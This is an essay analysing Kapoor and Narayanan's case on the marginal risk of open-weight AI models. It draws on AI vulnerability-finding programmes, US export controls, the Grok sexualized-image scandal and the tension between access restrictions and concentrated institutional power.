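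Cyberattacks provide the best test so far. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk low for open-weight models that find software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers break into a system. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models in this way. Attackers already had free tools such as fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to make it fail. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Closed models offered little extra protection, because defenders also look for flaws and a developer can't easily tell them from attackers. Both ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 found a recent security flaw when shown the code that contained it.

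This rating depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the offense-defense balance (whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability).

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they underestimated how fast AI's cybersecurity capabilities could improve.

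Some defenders did get the best tools first, but only because a company restricted access. In April 2026 Anthropic declared its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and started Project Glasswing. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how the project gives Mythos to partners in industry and open-source software so they can look for flaws in critical programs. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. Still, the first assumption behind the low rating held up partly because of a temporary access limit of the kind Toner recommends.

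The second assumption has held up less well. Anthropic reports some of the flaws it finds to the maintainers of open-source programs and lists them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers an analysis of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

| Glasswing findings on November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
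| All findings | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those listed: duplicates | 1,654 |
| Of those listed: withdrawn | 419 |
| Of those listed: not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Of those listed: reported but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those listed: marked fixed | 217 |

In the roughly eight weeks before that date, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Progress is limited by how quickly people can check and fix the flaws. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws, and it has sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities.

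The ledger makes the project look worse than it is. As Cornelißen points out, it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also updates it only occasionally. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 officially recorded flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. But even if the true number of fixes were several times higher, the backlog would still be large.

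The security industry recorded over 100,000 software flaws between January and mid-November 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports VulnCheck's view that researchers found most of them with the help of AI, and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share has held, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

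Google's figures, which use a much narrower count, also show an increase. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, rather than to a surge in attacks on previously unknown flaws. They think attackers may be using language models to compare software before and after a fix, which reveals the flaw.

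In early 2026, an AI agent used by security researchers found a serious flaw in software made by BeyondTrust. Within four days of the public announcement, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw, and five more groups followed within a week. Keeping the strongest models private doesn't prevent such attacks, because the announcement and the fix show attackers where to look, and a weaker model may be enough to develop the exploit.

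VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Glasswing may have found the flaws before attackers did, or attackers may have had easier targets. Nobody can say what attackers would have found if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April.

Kapoor and Narayanan were right that defenders need much more than access to good models, since fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. But their low rating of the marginal risk looks out of date, because attacks have increased and one of the assumptions behind the rating now looks weaker. The attack counts don't separate open-weight models from closed ones, so they can't be used to re-estimate the marginal risk of open release.

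### Restrictions might still stop novices

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is most convincing for skilled or well-funded attackers. A foreign intelligence agency can build its own model, and an experienced hacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight one. But much of the worry about AI misuse concerns lone actors with little skill, who are the most likely to give up when a chatbot refuses or asks for identification.

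Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, 10 of them are experts, and each expert does 100 times as much damage as each novice. A restriction that stops 90% of the novices and none of the experts would reduce the total damage by about 45%. If each expert does 10,000 times as much damage, the same restriction would reduce the total by less than 1%. The value of an imperfect restriction therefore depends on who does the damage, which differs between kinds of attack. In biology, a single successful attack could be catastrophic, so stopping novices would matter a great deal if AI could bring them close to success. The trial evidence so far suggests that its help has been modest.

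Restrictions tend not to stop novices for long, though, because one skilled person can adapt an open-weight model and share it, as happened with AI-generated intimate images. Limiting access to closed models therefore protects against novices until an open-weight model becomes as capable and someone makes it easy for them to use.

### American policy since 2024

In its July 2024 report, NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to gather evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were writing about rumors that the government would require AI companies to have licenses.

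The following month the government intervened against closed models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for every customer in the world. (It has since released newer versions of both.)

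The episode supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that restrictions can do harm, since honest customers lost access along with everyone else. It also shows that a government can cut off a closed model very quickly. A government cannot do this to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. An American ban on publishing weights would not stop a developer in another country from releasing a similar model.

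## Does a focus on lone attackers neglect harm done by institutions?

Restricting access to a model affects only the people who lose access. An employer that screens job applicants with AI, or a police force that uses it for surveillance, would usually keep its access. Kapoor and Narayanan have written about harm by powerful institutions since 2023, and they have come to rank it above misuse by attackers. But they have said less than one might expect about whether worrying about lone attackers leads people to neglect institutional harm.

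Kapoor and Narayanan come closest to making this argument in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a March 2023 post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. The letter, from the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that it focused on speculative harms, including floods of malicious propaganda, and distracted from existing ones, such as companies building image generators from artists' work without paying them and workers earning less than $2 an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. They added that fear of propagandists gives AI companies a perfect excuse to keep their models locked down. However, they gave no figures on how attention or money was divided, and the worries they said had "sucked up the oxygen" were about machines taking over, not lone attackers.

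Two months later, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from people who use technology to accumulate power and wealth. They thought AI industry leaders were proposing rules that would cement their own position. But they also warned about a "rogue human" assisted by AI, whom they considered far more likely to cause harm than a rogue AI, so Narayanan, at least, was not dismissing misuse as a distraction (Kapoor was not an author).

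### Power in the 2024 paper

The risk analysis by Kapoor and colleagues covers only deliberate misuse. They discuss institutional power in a separate section on the benefits of open weights.

One benefit of open models is that more people can decide what a model may do, because developers who build on an open model can change its behavior. The developer of a closed model makes that decision alone, even though people increasingly rely on such models to find information and communicate. Open weights also make it easier to avoid depending on a single model, whose flaws every application built on it would share. Kapoor and colleagues compare this danger with Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened a huge number of computers because so many used Intel or ARM-based processors.

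They also expect open weights to help smaller companies compete. Training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in computing at early 2024 prices, and a company that builds on the finished weights avoids that cost. The remaining benefits are faster innovation, easier research and more outside scrutiny. For example, a hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and a researcher can repeat an experiment at a point when a closed model would have been retired by its developer.

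Kapoor and colleagues doubt that free model weights will reduce concentration in computing and specialized chips. A startup that gets its weights for free still has to buy or rent hardware from the same few suppliers. They also acknowledge that the economic benefits are largely undocumented, and that some may never appear if customers choose models mainly for their quality. They found a similar lack of evidence in most of the misuse studies they reviewed.

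### Why they rank systemic risks higher

Kapoor and Narayanan set out their broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control.

Kapoor and Narayanan list several "systemic" risks, which are large in scale and go beyond the immediate effects of any one AI system. These include discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. If AI is a normal technology, they write, such risks are far more important than accidents, arms races, misuse, or AI that acts against the intentions of its developers and users. Their reason is that systemic harms arise when people and organizations use AI to advance their own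 interests, which amplifies society's existing instabilities. They cite the Industrial Revolution, with its harsh working conditions and exploitation, as a precedent. They don't expect these harms to threaten humanity's survival. They also leave military AI out of the essay, although they call it an area of concern.

The ranking therefore depends on whether Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI is right. It also compares people using AI for their own ends with an AI that escapes human control, rather than lone attackers with institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan count terrorism and cyberwarfare among those uses, along with business practices that increase inequality, which they consider the most common.

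Kapoor and Narayanan's treatment of bioterrorism is hard to reconcile with this ranking. They accept that the risk of biological weapons is real, but they say it is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Discrimination and inequality also existed before AI. Their earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions of their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these, it reports, rely on decades-old statistical techniques. If marginal risk is the right measure for a chatbot that explains how a virus spreads, it should also be the right measure for software that rejects job applicants. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that institutions use AI every day on millions of people, so AI will add more to the harm done by institutions than to the harm done by lone attackers.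 That is plausible, but to show it they would also need a baseline and a measurement of how much harm AI adds.

### Could restrictions make powerful institutions stronger?

If the main danger comes from institutions that keep their access, limiting everyone else's access does little to reduce it. This follows from Kapoor and Narayanan's account, though they don't state it. They do argue at length that limiting access would give a few companies and the state more power.

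In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing AI developers could give a few companies too much power. If only licensed developers could build the most advanced models, a few of them would supply everyone else. Employers who all screened résumés with the same tool might all reject the same applicant. If most people used chatbots from a few providers, those providers would have outsized influence over what speech is acceptable, and perhaps over what people believe. Licensed companies could also dismiss outside critics as too uninformed to have a say in policy. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and evaluate advanced models instead.

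In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan are more concerned about the state. They are wary of measures that act before any harm occurs, burden people who aren't responsible for it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They recall that terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to an expansion of FBI surveillance. As a recent warning sign, they cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

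A license requirement could drive out honest competitors while leaving criminals free to ignore it. This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that restrictions are unenforceable. If an attacker can get hold of a restricted model, a startup presumably can too, but the startup has to obey the law.

The size of this effect is less clear. Large technology companies already have a great deal of power over AI without any licensing system, and Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) attributes this to their existing market power and exclusionary practices. Requiring the largest developers to test their models before release would probably add little to that power, but a ban on open weights could add a lot, because it would remove the free alternative to these companies' products.

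### Grok and the limits of controlling access

A scandal over the chatbot Grok in early 2026 shows how a company can cause harm with a model it fully controls. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned the social media platform X, where users could ask the chatbot to alter photos of real people and Grok's account would post the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on December 31, 2025, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the nine days starting then, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

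Conger and colleagues used AI models to examine 525,000 of the images, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group that Musk had once sued, put the share at 65%, or just over three million, counting men and children as well. It also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. It extrapolated that figure from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The group counted swimwear and underwear as sexual, so some of the images may not have been illegal.

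Tools for undressing people in photos already existed, but no platform this large had ever built one in. For comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

Users typed the requests, so this was misuse in the ordinary sense, and much of it was by people acting alone. But the company built the tool, ran it and published what it produced. Vergnolle (2026) cites reporting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025 (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. In one, it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

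In the 2024 assessment of intimate images, closed models had an advantage because their developers can at least try to block requests for such images. Grok shows how much this advantage depends on the developer. Limits on who may download or buy advanced models would not have changed how xAI ran Grok. A license that required working safeguards could have, so the argument applies to rules about who has a model and not to every form of licensing.

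The case also counts in favor of closed models. On January 8, X restricted image creation to users who paid for certain features, and the number of images fell significantly. A week later, it said it would stop Grok's account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. Nobody could have imposed these limits on a model that people had already downloaded. But the limits did not cover Grok's own app or website, and The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still making sexualized images when users said the subjects had not consented.

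Regulating what companies do with their models can also be slow. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on January 12. As of October, it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not yet decided whether X broke the law, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The investigation excludes xAI because British law limits what Ofcom can do about images made by standalone chatbots, as MLex reports in *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The European Commission announced its own investigation on January 26 in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), writing that the risks "seem to have materialised". It had not reached a decision by early December, when a European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle wonders whether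 enforcing the existing rules would do more good than adding new ones.

### Can governments do both?

In the 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that a compromise in which a government limits access to dangerous models and also regulates the companies that keep them is unlikely to work, because some measures against one danger make another worse. Restricting powerful models to a few developers might help to contain a superintelligent AI, but it would concentrate the market. Promoting open models would reduce that concentration but might make such an AI harder to contain.

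This is a real conflict, but it involves only some policies. Kapoor and Narayanan list many policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be like, including whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting, transparency requirements and support for the free press. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they should have been clearer that resilience also helps against diffuse harms, not just potential catastrophes. In May 2026 they described American export controls on chips as a modest intervention. A law against discriminatory hiring software doesn't conflict with one that delays the release of an open model for a few months, and a legislature can pass both if it has the time.

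### Could one rare attack outweigh the everyday harms?

Everyday harms may be more common, but a single attack could kill millions. As a hypothetical example, if AI added a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10 million people, the average would be 10,000 deaths a year. If the added chance were one in a million, the average would be 10.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nobody knows which figure to use. There is no set of similar past events to learn from and no precise model, so estimates of AI risk are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

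These are good reasons not to base a policy on one forecast. But if nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophic attack, it is hard to be confident that inequality and surveillance matter far more than that risk. Kapoor and Narayanan's better answer is resilience, since governments can tighten controls on dangerous materials without restricting any model. They also note a long-standing argument that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and would welcome it if fear of AI led governments to spend more.

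### Open weights help abusive institutions too

The features of open models that protect a hospital's patient records would also let a secret police force search intercepted messages without the developer finding out. The developer's inability to monitor or recall an open model helps a government or a large company just as it helps a lone attacker. The developer of a closed model can refuse such customers, although it may choose to serve them for the revenue.

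Kapoor and Narayanan don't appear to have answered this objection directly. Their closest response is that rival states can catch up with the best models within months. If so, withholding weights from a country with a strong AI industry would achieve little. But a small dictatorship or a private surveillance firm probably can't train a leading model, and if closed developers refuse to serve it, an open-weight model may be the best it can get.
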